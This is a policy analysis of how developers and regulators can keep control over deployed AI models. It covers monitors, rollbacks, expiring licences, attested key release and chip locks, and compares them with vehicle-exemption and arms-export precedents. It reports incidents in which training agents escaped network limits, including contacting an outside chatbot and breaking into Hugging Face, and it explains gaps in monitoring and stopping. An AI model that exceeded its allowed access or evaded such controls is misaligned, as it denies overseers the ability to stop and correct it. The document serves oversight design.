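A developer can investigate only the records it has kept. In 2025, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default for customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. If the police discover the bank fraud after three months, logs like these will have been deleted. Keeping logs for years would help the police, but it would also give thieves more to steal and expose far more innocent people's conversations to staff and courts.

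Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, want none of their data kept. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer deletes requests and answers after processing them. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer cannot search past traffic for a newly discovered method of attack, or easily show a banned customer what it did wrong.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its API, describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions when it does something consequential, such as deleting files or sending sensitive data. An alert about a zero-retention customer may give no reason, in which case the customer has to use the identifying numbers it receives to find the problem in its own records. OpenAI says its alerts are not a complete audit history, so a customer that keeps no records may never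 learn what its agent did.

A regulator can allow zero retention if the customer is required to keep the logs and produce them in an investigation. This suits a hospital, whose main worry is an agent that malfunctions, but it would let a fraudster control the evidence against him. For less trusted customers, the developer could delete the text and keep only the classifier's scores, the times and the account. An investigator could spot a suspicious pattern in these records but would seldom have enough information to judge it.

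Another approach is privacy-preserving analysis. Clio, a system introduced by Anthropic in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and labels the groups, and analysts see only groups that include enough different users. Anthropic has used it to find networks of accounts producing spam. Clio could reveal a new type of fraud as it spreads, but the minimum group size that protects ordinary users also hides someone working alone on a weapon. To ban anyone, staff would still have to trace a group back to particular accounts and review their activity.

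### What keeps going after the model stops

Stopping a chatbot usually stops the harm it was doing, but an agent may already have sent messages, deleted files or started a program that runs without it. OpenAI warns customers that its monitor works asynchronously, reviewing actions while the agent carries on, so an action may be complete before the monitor reacts. Stopping the conversation does not undo that action. Even an alert that a block succeeded does not confirm that the agent has stopped, so the customer has to check its own systems.

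What this monitor can do also depends on how the customer's software is built. On the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface, the monitor can stop an agent if the software preserves the conversation in one of several ways that OpenAI can follow. Otherwise, it can send an alert but cannot stop the agent automatically. The monitor does not cover software that uses the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks apply. Customers can therefore put their agents beyond the automatic stop through an ordinary technical choice, and a regulator who learned only that OpenAI monitors agents on its API would not know this.

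Who may restart a stopped agent depends on what went wrong. OpenAI has described a monitor for long-running agents that pauses the session and lets the user continue after a false alarm. That makes sense if the agent has ignored its user, who is the best judge of what it was supposed to do. It would not stop the bank fraudster, who would press "continue". On the API, customers have no general way to resume a conversation that the misalignment monitor has stopped, so they may lose the whole task to a false alarm.

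Stopping a model also doesn't cancel its credentials. An agent that sends email or rents servers holds passwords or digital keys for those services, and a program it left behind can go on using them after the developer stops the model. Only the customer or the service that issued the keys can cancel them. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A customer that connects agents to bank accounts or industrial equipment needs something similar.

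To save time, the developer's own servers may also cache credentials, storing a record that a user has permission instead of checking every request with a central system. If a server keeps that record for an hour, a banned user may keep access for up to an hour. A shorter caching period ends access sooner, but the central system then has to handle more checks, and its failure can interrupt the service for everyone.

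Developers also sell their models through other companies. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish partners that send requests to the developer from those that run their own copy of the model. In the first arrangement, the developer may see only one large account that thousands of unknown people use. It can block the account, which cuts off everyone, or ask the partner to find the offender. In the second, the partner's staff have to shut the model down, and the developer may not see the traffic at all. The framework recommends keeping a complete record of who has access, by what means, and where each copy runs. Without it, a developer could shut down its own service and leave the same model running in a partner's data centre.

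### Withdrawing a released model: GPT-4o

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT users more than once, with very different results. The model was already deployed in both 2025 cases.

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday 27 April, before the rollback, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly mitigated much of the problem. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

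OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems. That was reasonable for a fault such as flattery, but if a model were giving out instructions for a weapon, the developer would have to disconnect users first and restore the service later. A condition that sets one time limit for both cases will be too strict for flattery or too lax for weapon instructions.

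OpenAI met resistance from users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many protested that they had lost a model whose manner they preferred, and some described it as a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying subscribers could have it back, and OpenAI restored it for them within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

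Safety concerns had not forced the August withdrawal, so OpenAI lost little by giving in to the protest. The protest still matters for a continuing-control condition, because the users most attached to a model will resist its withdrawal most strongly, and a flattering model is good at creating attachment. OpenAI replaced a model within a day in April, but in August it reversed a withdrawal within days when paying customers demanded it. A regulator that wants a dangerous model to stay withdrawn should require evidence that the developer has fixed the fault before the model returns.

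### How long misuse lasts before anyone notices

The condition's benefit, as the formula calculates it, depends heavily on how much of the harm is still to come when the developer acts. Misuse reports from Anthropic and OpenAI cover deployed models and provide only partial evidence on this.

Anthropic's best-documented case is an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it identified them, and published its findings in November. Its public account left out how long the campaign had been running before it was detected, so nobody outside the company can tell how late the investigation began.

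OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. This shows that the company finds misuse and acts on it, but not what share of such networks it finds. A regulator would learn more from the dates of the first harmful request, the first alarm and the last successful request in each case. The developer can usually find these dates in its logs once it has identified the accounts, if it kept the logs long enough.

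Some delay between an alarm and a ban is deliberate. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes let an attacker continue for a while to learn who the attacker is and how to keep them out. A rule that punished every hour of delay would discourage this, and the attacker might return through accounts that the developer had not yet found.

### Halting a job in training

OpenAI's fastest published stopping time applies to training and research, not to the service its customers use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes between research, employee use and public release. An English summary, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), says the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job.

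OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that connects every research inference workload, including training, evaluation and data processing. When a monitor or staff member decides to stop a job, Control Room marks it as terminated. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that cached permissions can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds and that OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

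Two features of Control Room would suit a continuing-control condition. The stop happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into a program. Control Room also fails closed, meaning that the jobs it covers lose permission to run if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models and that the company is extending it to others. Failing closed is easier to accept in research, where a fault delays an experiment, than in a hospital, where a fault could cut off a tool that doctors are using.

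The 35-second halt begins only when somebody gives the order, and an incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long that can take. During a training task, an agent exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

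OpenAI had already tried to shorten the time staff take to decide whether to pause a model's activity. Under the rules it described in August, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates, according to Axios, that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier page might not have been enough, since staff did receive a warning on 27 June and let the run continue. The more important change is that staff are now expected to pause when in doubt, although the September incident suggests they may still take longer than the rule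 allows.

OpenAI has published no comparable time for its public service. According to 凤凰网, the company says that service runs on a more centralised system with its own procedures for withdrawing models and handling emergencies. Centralisation should make models easier to stop, and stopping the public service might well take less than 35 seconds. But a regulator cannot use the research figure as evidence of how long that would take, because the public service has different software, far more users, and partners who may also have to act.

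## Controlling copies that run on customers' machines

Once a customer has its own copy of a model, the developer can stop that copy without the customer's help only through a lock built in before delivery. Whether the customer will accept such a lock depends largely on why it wanted a local copy.

### Why customers want local copies

Banks and hospitals mainly want to keep sensitive data in their own buildings, and sometimes the law requires it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the Turkish bank Akbank is running Anthropic's Claude models on its premises, partly to comply with local rules on where its data must stay. However, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) lists Akbank only among organisations "looking to" do so. The chip designer NVIDIA says customers with heavy traffic may also want more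 predictable costs than paying per request gives them.

An army in the field, like a driverless car, can't rely on a network connection. The army may also fear that a foreign supplier will switch the model off during a war.

Some of these motives are much more compatible with continuing control than others. A bank that wants privacy can accept a developer that can stop the model, as long as the developer can't read the bank's data. But an army that fears being cut off wants a local copy because it expects the developer to be unable to stop it, so a regulator can't satisfy that army without giving up part of the condition.

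Some customers can have a model on site without running it themselves. In December 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Requests and answers stay on site, and Amazon says Anthropic has no access to them. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) notes that AWS still manages the equipment through one of its ordinary cloud regions, so the site is not fully independent.

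This arrangement gives the customer privacy without handing over the model's weights. But AWS operates the machines, so Anthropic would probably need AWS's help to shut a model down. The effectiveness of a condition that binds only Anthropic would then depend on Anthropic's contract with AWS.

### Ending a licence by notice

A developer can revoke a customer's copy of a model legally, by ending the customer's right to use it, or technically, by making the copy stop working. It can have either power without the other, and most contracts provide at least the legal one because the clause takes almost no effort to write.

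Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, the licence for material that customers install on their own systems ends when the customer's agreement ends or when OpenAI gives written notice. The customer must then permanently delete the material and all copies of it.

The clause covers software, code, containers (packaged programs) and "data". It does not mention model weights, though "data" could include them. But customers may use the material only with OpenAI's services, so OpenAI probably meant supporting software, not a model that works on its own.

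The clause also doesn't require customers to prove that they have deleted anything. A customer could easily overlook a copy in a backup, or deliberately keep one without telling OpenAI. OpenAI would have to find out, sue and win a court order, and the copy could keep running in the meantime. The threat of a lawsuit is probably enough to make a bank comply, because it has to worry about its reputation and its own regulator, but a criminal gang would ignore it.

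### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

To stop a copy without the customer's help, a developer can deliver the weights encrypted and control who gets the key. NVIDIA has published a design that does this with remote attestation.

The developer first builds a software image that contains everything needed to run the model. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy stating which software and hardware may receive the decryption key, then loads the key and the policy onto a key server at the customer's site. The machine's operator starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the computer cannot read.

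Before the model can run, a program called a verifier sends the virtual machine a new random number. The virtual machine replies with evidence about its own software, the processor, and the graphics chip that does most of the model's calculations. The reply is tied to the random number, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. If the evidence matches the approved values, the key server confirms who is asking and sends the key over a secure channel. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

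Attestation can prove that approved software is running on approved hardware, but it cannot show what the customer does with the model's answers. It therefore makes only part of the business agreement enforceable, although NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes it as "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable".

To revoke the copy, the developer disables the key. In the tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model then fails to decrypt when the machine starts. But a running copy has already decrypted its weights and doesn't need the key again until it restarts, which on a server could be months later. To stop it sooner, the developer has to build a mechanism into the image, such as a timer that shuts the model down unless it receives permission each day. The customer can't simply remove the timer, because an altered image would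 fail attestation and never receive the key.

If the key server is on the customer's premises, the customer can disconnect it from the outside world, and the developer's instruction to disable a key may then never reach it. The server would keep approving restarts under the old policy unless its own permission also expired.

Sealing a copy this way also ends most monitoring of how it is used. In NVIDIA's design, the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers, and NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends not recording their contents by default. The developer decides which technical events the software reports, and the operator of the machine decides whether to collect them. If a bank employee used a local copy to write fraudulent messages, only the bank could notice.

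The developer could put a classifier that refuses forbidden requests inside the sealed image, where the customer could not remove it. But the developer would not learn which harmful requests the classifier had missed, so it would have little information for improving the classifier. A regulator that also wants monitoring could require the customer to keep the logs, as with a zero-retention contract.

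Researchers have defeated hardware protections of this kind before, so a regulator should treat a sealed copy as difficult but not impossible to extract or alter. Outsiders also have trouble judging how difficult this is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how NVIDIA's system works from scattered sources, because the technology is proprietary and lacks public specifications.

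### How long a licence should last

The timer in the sealed image is a simple form of expiring licence. The developer issues a signed permission with an end date, and the copy stops on that date unless it has received a new permission. The developer can revoke the copy just by not renewing the permission.

If a developer revokes a copy with a 30-day licence at a random moment, the copy keeps running for 15 days on average and 30 at most. A customer that expects revocation can renew the day before, so a regulator should plan for the full 30 days. If most of the damage would occur within a week, a 30-day licence is too slow to prevent much of it.

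A shorter licence stops the copy sooner but makes it more dependent on the server that renews it. Suppose the server fails for two days, starting at a random moment, and the copy requests a new licence only when the old one runs out. A copy with a one-day licence is certain to stop, while a copy with a 30-day licence stops only if the licence runs out during those two days, a 1 in 15 chance.

The customer can avoid many of these outages by renewing early. The table compares the two habits, using the same two-day failure.

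| Licence term | When the copy renews | Average time it runs after revocation | Longest time | Chance that the server failure stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | On expiry | 15 days | 30 days | 7% |
| 7 days | On expiry | 3.5 days | 7 days | 29% |
| 1 day | On expiry | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% |
| 30 days | Every day | 29.5 days | 30 days | 0% |
| 7 days | Every day | 6.5 days | 7 days | 0% |
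| 3 days | Every day | 2.5 days | 3 days | 0% |

Renewing a 30-day licence every day instead of on expiry removes the risk of an outage, but it nearly doubles the average time that a revoked copy keeps running, because the copy always has at least 29 days left. A three-day licence renewed daily has a lower risk of an outage than a 30-day licence renewed on expiry, and on average it stops a revoked copy sooner. It requires about 365 renewals a year instead of 12, and a connection that works nearly every day.

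A regulator can require a copy's licence to last as long as the longest outage the copy must run through, plus the time between renewals. A hospital that renews daily and must keep its copy running for two days without the server needs a three-day licence. A submarine on a 90-day patrol without contact needs a licence of at least 90 days, so the developer can't count on stopping its copy sooner.

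No choice of expiry date avoids this problem entirely, because a copy that has lost contact with the server can't distinguish a server failure from a customer unplugging the cable. Any time it is allowed to run without contact therefore helps dishonest customers as well as honest ones. The developer can send an immediate stop order to copies that are still connected, which works well for customers who cooperate, but it needs the expiry date to stop copies run by customers who don't.

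Backup licence servers reduce outages without lengthening the licence term, as long as one fault can't bring them all down. They matter most where stopping the system is dangerous. Under NVIDIA's tests, a model should stay off if the key server is unavailable when it starts, which protects the weights but could deprive doctors of a tool in the middle of a shift. A hospital therefore needs a fallback even if nobody ever revokes its licence. It would also need one if the developer went bankrupt, because every copy would stop within one licence term unless a successor took over the renewals.

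### Moving the licence into the chip

A skilled customer might attack the software that checks a licence. Two proposals from 2025 would have the chip check it instead.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licences for AI chips. Each licence permits a fixed amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. The licence provider signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that the customer cannot change, so it can recognise a forgery without contacting anyone. The licence also identifies its chip and carries a serial number, so the customer cannot use it on another chip or use it twice. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out the chip slows down or stops.

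Because the chip checks the licence itself, a technician could deliver the licence on a memory stick, which would suit an isolated site. But the licence allows a set amount of work, so it has no fixed end date. An allowance that lasts 30 days at full speed would last 300 days on a chip that does a tenth as much work a day. After revoking the licence, the provider would know how much more work the chip could do but not when the chip would stop.

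*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could require an unexpired licence for certain kinds of computation, or allow a model to run only on approved machines with its safeguards in place. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

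This design would let a supplier keep a model's safeguards in place without keeping the power to shut it down. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could give another state irrevocable private use of a model on such devices, while preventing the state from copying or changing the model or removing its safeguards. That might satisfy the army that fears being cut off, but it would breach a continuing-control condition, because the developer would have given up the ability to stop the model.

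The extra security is most valuable against determined customers. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who would spend little and fear discovery, those who would spend heavily in secret, and those who would spend heavily and don't care who knows. A bank is probably in the first group, for which a contract and a software lock may be enough. A foreign army could be in the third, and a regulator should not rely on a lock against that group without strong evidence that it withstands a well-funded attack.

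A developer can't set up chip-level control alone. The chip's manufacturer has to build it in, and someone, perhaps a government, has to issue the licences. Withholding a plain chip licence also stops every job on the chip, including other companies' models.

The table shows how far each mechanism had developed.

| Mechanism | Status | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Key release after attestation | On the market | A sealed copy, the next time it starts |
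| Intel On Demand, which sells licences for extra functions on Intel chips | On the market, for commercial purposes | The functions that the customer hasn't paid for |
| Offline licences for AI chips | Early research in 2025 | All work on the chip, once its allowance runs out |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposal in 2025, with several years of work ahead | Any computation that breaks the rules set for the device |

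Key release is well past the prototype stage. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce general availability of a version for containers, including a configuration that spreads a model over several H100 chips. The largest models need this configuration because they don't fit on one chip, and Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA's protection did not yet cover work shared between chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI as users of the technology for models on customers' premises. As a vendor's advertisement, it is better evidence that the product is in use than that it resists attack.

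Intel On Demand is the nearest thing to a prototype for chip licences, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a working example of selling chip functions by licence. But Intel designed it to collect payment, and a customer trying to avoid a fee is a much weaker opponent than a government trying to keep a forbidden model. Delay also makes control harder, because manufacturers are producing more and more AI chips without these mechanisms, so O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that owners could add to existing chips.

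### Updating a copy the customer holds

To update a sealed local copy, the developer prepares a new version, encrypts it and registers the measurements (digital fingerprints of the software) that the new version should produce. The customer's machine downloads the new version, restarts, passes attestation and receives the new key.

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that any change to the measured software, from the program that starts the machine to the one that runs the model, alters these measurements. The machine gets no key until someone has approved the new measurements. This prevents a customer from substituting a modified version, but it can also hinder the customer's own repairs. If a hospital urgently patches its machine's firmware, the verifier will reject the machine until someone approves the change. If approval is slow, the hospital could have to choose between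 running the machine with a known security flaw and going without the model.

If a customer refuses an update, the result depends on what the developer arranged beforehand. Under an ordinary software licence, the customer can often keep the old version. NVIDIA (2025), for example, encourages customers to install updates but lets them decline, at the risk that the old version will stop working properly with other products.

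The developer can retire the key to the old version of a sealed copy, which then runs only until its next restart. It can also refuse to renew an outdated version's licence, so that the customer must update before the current term ends or lose the model. Petrie and colleagues would similarly have the chip's security processor block the chip from working unless the processor installed new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. That would keep the chip's security and rules current, but the developer would still have to update the model separately.

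Customers can have good reasons to refuse an update. A hospital may have spent months testing one version, and an update can make a model worse, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in April 2025. A customer with a local copy of the earlier version could have avoided that fault by declining the update. If all customers had to install every update immediately, a faulty update would reach all of them.

The developer can limit this risk by letting customers test ordinary updates for a few weeks and retiring the old version immediately only if it is dangerous. It should also be able to undo an update. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the approved measurements of earlier versions for a rollback. It also calls for a record whenever someone stops the release of keys in an emergency, showing who did it, why and what it affected. A regulator could use such a record to check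 whether the developer used its control for safety or to pressure a customer.

### Open weights and licences that restrict use

Developers that publish a model's weights often attach conditions to their use. A behavioural-use licence lets people run a model but forbids certain uses, such as fraud or surveillance. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, explains that licences for open-weight models are increasingly customised. Some limit commercial use or the volume of use, and some forbid using the model or its outputs to train a competing model.

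Licence terms influence companies that a breach could hurt. The law firm Cooley advises checking before deployment that the licence permits the intended use, and a company that pays for this advice will probably follow it. But whoever runs the model is also responsible for monitoring its use and maintaining its safeguards, so the developer learns of a breach only if someone reports it or the results become public.

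To enforce a licence in court, the developer has to identify the user, find a court with authority over them and prove that they used the model in a forbidden way. Winning may stop that user, but it doesn't recall copies that others have downloaded. The lawsuit may also come too late, since a fraud can be over before the developer finds out who committed it. Some open-source licences permit almost any use, so the developer may have no breach to sue over.

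After a fully open release, the developer can rely only on legal terms, because the technical methods depend on withholding a key or a renewal, and unencrypted weights need neither. Users can avoid a timer in the developer's software by running the weights with other software, and they can keep the old version if the developer publishes a safer one.

Controls built into chips could in principle reach these copies, since they would act on the machine whatever model it was running. But they would work only on chips that had them, and Petrie and colleagues expect that determined users will always find chips that don't. The controls also could not always detect misuse. If someone uses a model to search software for security flaws, the chip cannot detect whether they intend to repair the flaws or exploit them.

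## Writing the terms: lessons from driverless-vehicle exemptions and arms exports

The closest precedents for a continuing-control condition come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards. Many of these standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to leave out mirrors or a steering wheel may need an exemption. The law lets NHTSA grant one on terms it considers appropriate, and the agency has used this power to require two companies to keep control of their vehicles.

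### Nuro: control for the life of the vehicle

In February 2020 NHTSA exempted Nuro's R2X, a small electric delivery vehicle, from rules on mirrors, windshields and backup cameras. The R2X had no seats or manual controls and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) explains that mirrors help human drivers and safe glass protects the people inside, but the R2X would carry nobody. The exemption let Nuro build up to 2,500 a year for two years.

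Nuro's exemption requires the company to keep "ownership and operational control" of the vehicles for their whole life. Nuro must be able to issue a "stop order" that makes every deployed vehicle stop operating, safely and as quickly as possible, if Nuro or NHTSA decides that the vehicles pose an unreasonable or unforeseen risk. After a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, Nuro must stop the whole fleet immediately, tell NHTSA within 24 hours, and get the agency's approval before restarting.

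The terms don't require anyone to watch the vehicles remotely. Nuro had remote operators who could take over driving as a fallback, but they appear only in the terms' reporting duties. Nuro must report a crash within 24 hours and supply detailed data within another seven days. If a remote operator was driving during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, Nuro must describe what the operator did and any technical problem, such as a delayed signal. Every 90 days, it must report how far the vehicles travelled under software and under remote control, each remote takeover, any traffic violations, and any material change to the software or its operating conditions.

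NHTSA did not need to judge Nuro's self-driving software to grant the exemption, but it concluded that the law let it set terms about more than the features it was waiving. An AI regulator with a similarly broad power could make even a narrow approval conditional on the developer keeping control of the system. But the power has limits, and when a commenter asked for a release handle inside the cargo compartments, NHTSA replied that it had no legal basis to impose a safety standard that did not apply to this class of vehicle.

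An AI regulator should not copy Nuro's terms word for word. Read literally, the stop-order term requires Nuro to be able to issue the order, but not to issue it when NHTSA asks. (If Nuro refused, the agency could end the exemption or use its ordinary enforcement powers.) The term also sets no time limit and requires no test. The ownership term does not cover the sale of the company itself. If another firm bought Nuro, Nuro would still own the vehicles and so still comply, even with someone new in charge. The terms also do not provide for a successor if Nuro goes bankrupt while its vehicles still work.

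### Zoox: widening permission in steps

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel. In August 2025 NHTSA allowed it to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads under a separate law for research and demonstrations. NHTSA (2025) barred Zoox from selling a vehicle, transferring possession or title, or licensing it for use, except on terms the agency authorised. Zoox could carry members of the public but not charge them fares.

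This ban is a better template for AI than Nuro's ownership term. A developer that gives a customer its model's weights usually keeps legal ownership and grants a licence, so a rule covering only ownership would miss most of the transfers that matter.

Zoox also had to keep a trained remote assistant on duty whenever the vehicles were running, ready to make any of them stop, stay stopped or pull over. The assistants could not normally drive the vehicles remotely, except for short tasks such as recovering one that was stuck.

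At first Zoox could run only 50 vehicles at a time. To lift this cap, it had to report on a full month of operation, supply some further data, meet NHTSA and "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback. None of these steps required good results, so the cap would have lifted even after a bad month unless NHTSA used the discretion it had kept to modify, suspend or revoke the permission.

In July 2026, Zoox then received a commercial exemption from parts of eight safety standards, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). According to Carrier Management (2026), Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years and charge fares if state and local authorities agree, but it can't sell the vehicles to the public. Its remote operators must be in the US, and it must publish maps of where the vehicles run.

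The main change since Nuro is how NHTSA sets the terms. The agency's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that one set of terms for a vehicle's whole life is often impractical, because the software improves and a small, slow service in one area may grow into something quite different. The grant therefore contains a permanent term that places the vehicles under continuing oversight, while a separate document, called an Operational Authorization, contains the detailed rules. The agency issues the first authorization with the grant. The company can then ask to operate in new places or use new abilities, and the agency can replace the authorization without reopening the exemption.

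Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, summarises the conditions of Zoox's authorization. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather, report monthly and disclose major software and hardware releases. It must also have a "kill switch" so that all the vehicles can be ordered to stop if someone identifies an imminent safety risk. NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion.

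The exemption itself is harder to withdraw. Under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the agency can end or change an exemption only if it no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law, or if the company obtained it with false or misleading information. The agency can tighten the detailed rules quickly because they are in the authorization, but it can loosen them just as quickly. It invited public comment on possible terms before granting the exemption, but for later authorizations it promises in the guidance only to publish them as it issues them. An AI regulator using this method could require public comment before it widens a permission but not before it narrows one.

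Keeping control of the vehicles required little change from Zoox, which had already told the agency that it owned its fleet and did not sell to third parties. It also made repairs easy, because Zoox did not have to persuade other owners to install updates. When Zoox found in 2025 that its software could misjudge a car approaching slowly from the side, it recalled the software and, according to NHTSA, had repaired every affected driverless vehicle on public roads by 17 April.

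Terms attached to an exemption can lapse when the exemption is no longer needed. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most robotaxis on US roads already meet the standards and need no exemption, and that NHTSA is revising all eight standards that Zoox could not meet. A future Zoox vehicle might comply with the revised standards, leaving NHTSA with no exemption to attach terms to. A general statutory duty would avoid this problem because it would apply whether or not a product needed special permission.

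### What happens when an exemption ends

The two kinds of permission end differently. When the demonstration permission ended, Zoox had 15 days to prove what it had done with the vehicles. It could export them, destroy them or certify that it would keep them off public roads. If it failed to provide acceptable proof, the agency could refuse its future applications.

The end date of a commercial exemption applies only to manufacturing. NHTSA explains that vehicles built under the exemption remain subject to its terms for life, so a robotaxi that Zoox builds in July 2028 could carry passengers for years afterwards. If Zoox properly applies for renewal at least 60 days before the end date, it can continue manufacturing until the agency decides. NHTSA would have to act separately to take existing vehicles off the road, for example by revoking the Operational Authorization.

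Vehicles can also move from one kind of permission to the other. Under a rule that NHTSA issued with the Zoox grant, a commercial exemption can cover vehicles built before the exemption took effect, including demonstration vehicles.

An AI approval can't simply use the manufacturing date, because making another copy of a model takes almost no time or money. It needs one date after which the developer may accept no new customers, so that a hospital, for example, isn't cut off a week after signing up. It also needs a later date by which every copy must stop running, because old copies could otherwise run indefinitely. Between the two dates, existing customers can move to another system while the developer still monitors and repairs the old one.

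### Arms exports: control after the sale

A government that sells weapons can't keep ownership or operational control, because the buyer wants to use them itself. The US instead keeps the right to approve or refuse later transfers and new uses. Under the Arms Export Control Act, it may sell defence equipment only to a buyer that agrees to get the President's consent before transferring title or possession outside its own government, or using the equipment for another purpose. State Department rules impose a similar limit on weapons that companies export directly.

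A supplier's right to approve transfers of the arms it exports can last for decades. Denmark and the Netherlands began flying American-designed F-16 fighters around 1980 and still needed US approval to give some to Ukraine in 2023. Both governments asked for approval because they valued their alliance with the US and expected to buy more from it.

A 1996 amendment to the Act added checks on how buyers use the weapons. The checks must, to the extent practicable, give reasonable assurance that a buyer is following the rules on use, transfer and security. The Defense Department checks government-to-government sales through its Golden Sentry programme, and the State Department checks commercial exports through Blue Lantern. For the most sensitive items, such as shoulder-fired missiles, officials compare serial numbers with an inventory.

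Auditors have found serious gaps in these checks. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion (59%) of the $1.7 billion of closely tracked equipment the US had given Ukraine. The figures dated from June 2023, when the war made inspection difficult. An overdue inventory does not mean that anyone had diverted the weapons, and the inspector general did not try to establish whether anyone had.

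The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a different weakness in 2022 when it studied military aid to Central America. The Defense Department had not evaluated whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only for its intended purpose. Inspectors can confirm that a vehicle is in the right depot without learning whether soldiers used it to intimidate protesters. Similarly, remote attestation can verify a customer's copy of a model without showing what the customer uses it for.

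If a buyer breaks its promise, the US can refuse further sales, training and spare parts. This is a strong threat to an air force, because fighters soon stop flying without parts. It would be much weaker against someone with an unsealed copy of a model, which needs no parts and can run as long as its owner has a suitable computer. A right of consent is therefore useful for AI mainly where the customer wants future updates or the copy contains a lock.

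### A drafting list for an AI approval

Anyone writing a continuing-control condition can use these precedents as a checklist, with some changes for software.

1. Scope. The approval should name the model and the uses it covers, and say which changes need fresh permission. Zoox could install later software with at least the same functionality, but needed permission to change the vehicle's capabilities and had to allow the agency 45 days to respond. That is too slow for a developer that repairs its safeguards every week. Fixes and rollbacks should need only notice, while new abilities, tools or types of customer should need permission. A large enough change should count as a new model. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption for an Electric Vehicle* similarly warns that raising a low-speed vehicle's top speed above the limit for its class could amount to manufacturing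 a new vehicle.

2. Transfer. The ban should cover selling, licensing, lending and publishing the weights, including those of any version the developer has retrained. A cloud company that runs its own copy should need the regulator's consent and accept the same duties as the developer.

3. Minimum control functions. The developer should be able to monitor, restrict, update, roll back and stop the model, with a time limit for each. It should also have a duty to use these powers when it receives a valid order. The stop must be safe, since stopping can cause harm too: Zoox has to report any vehicle that is stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. A developer whose customers include hospitals should have to show that they have a fallback.

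4. Reporting deadlines. Each deadline should start from an event that the developer can't easily redefine. The table below suggests some.

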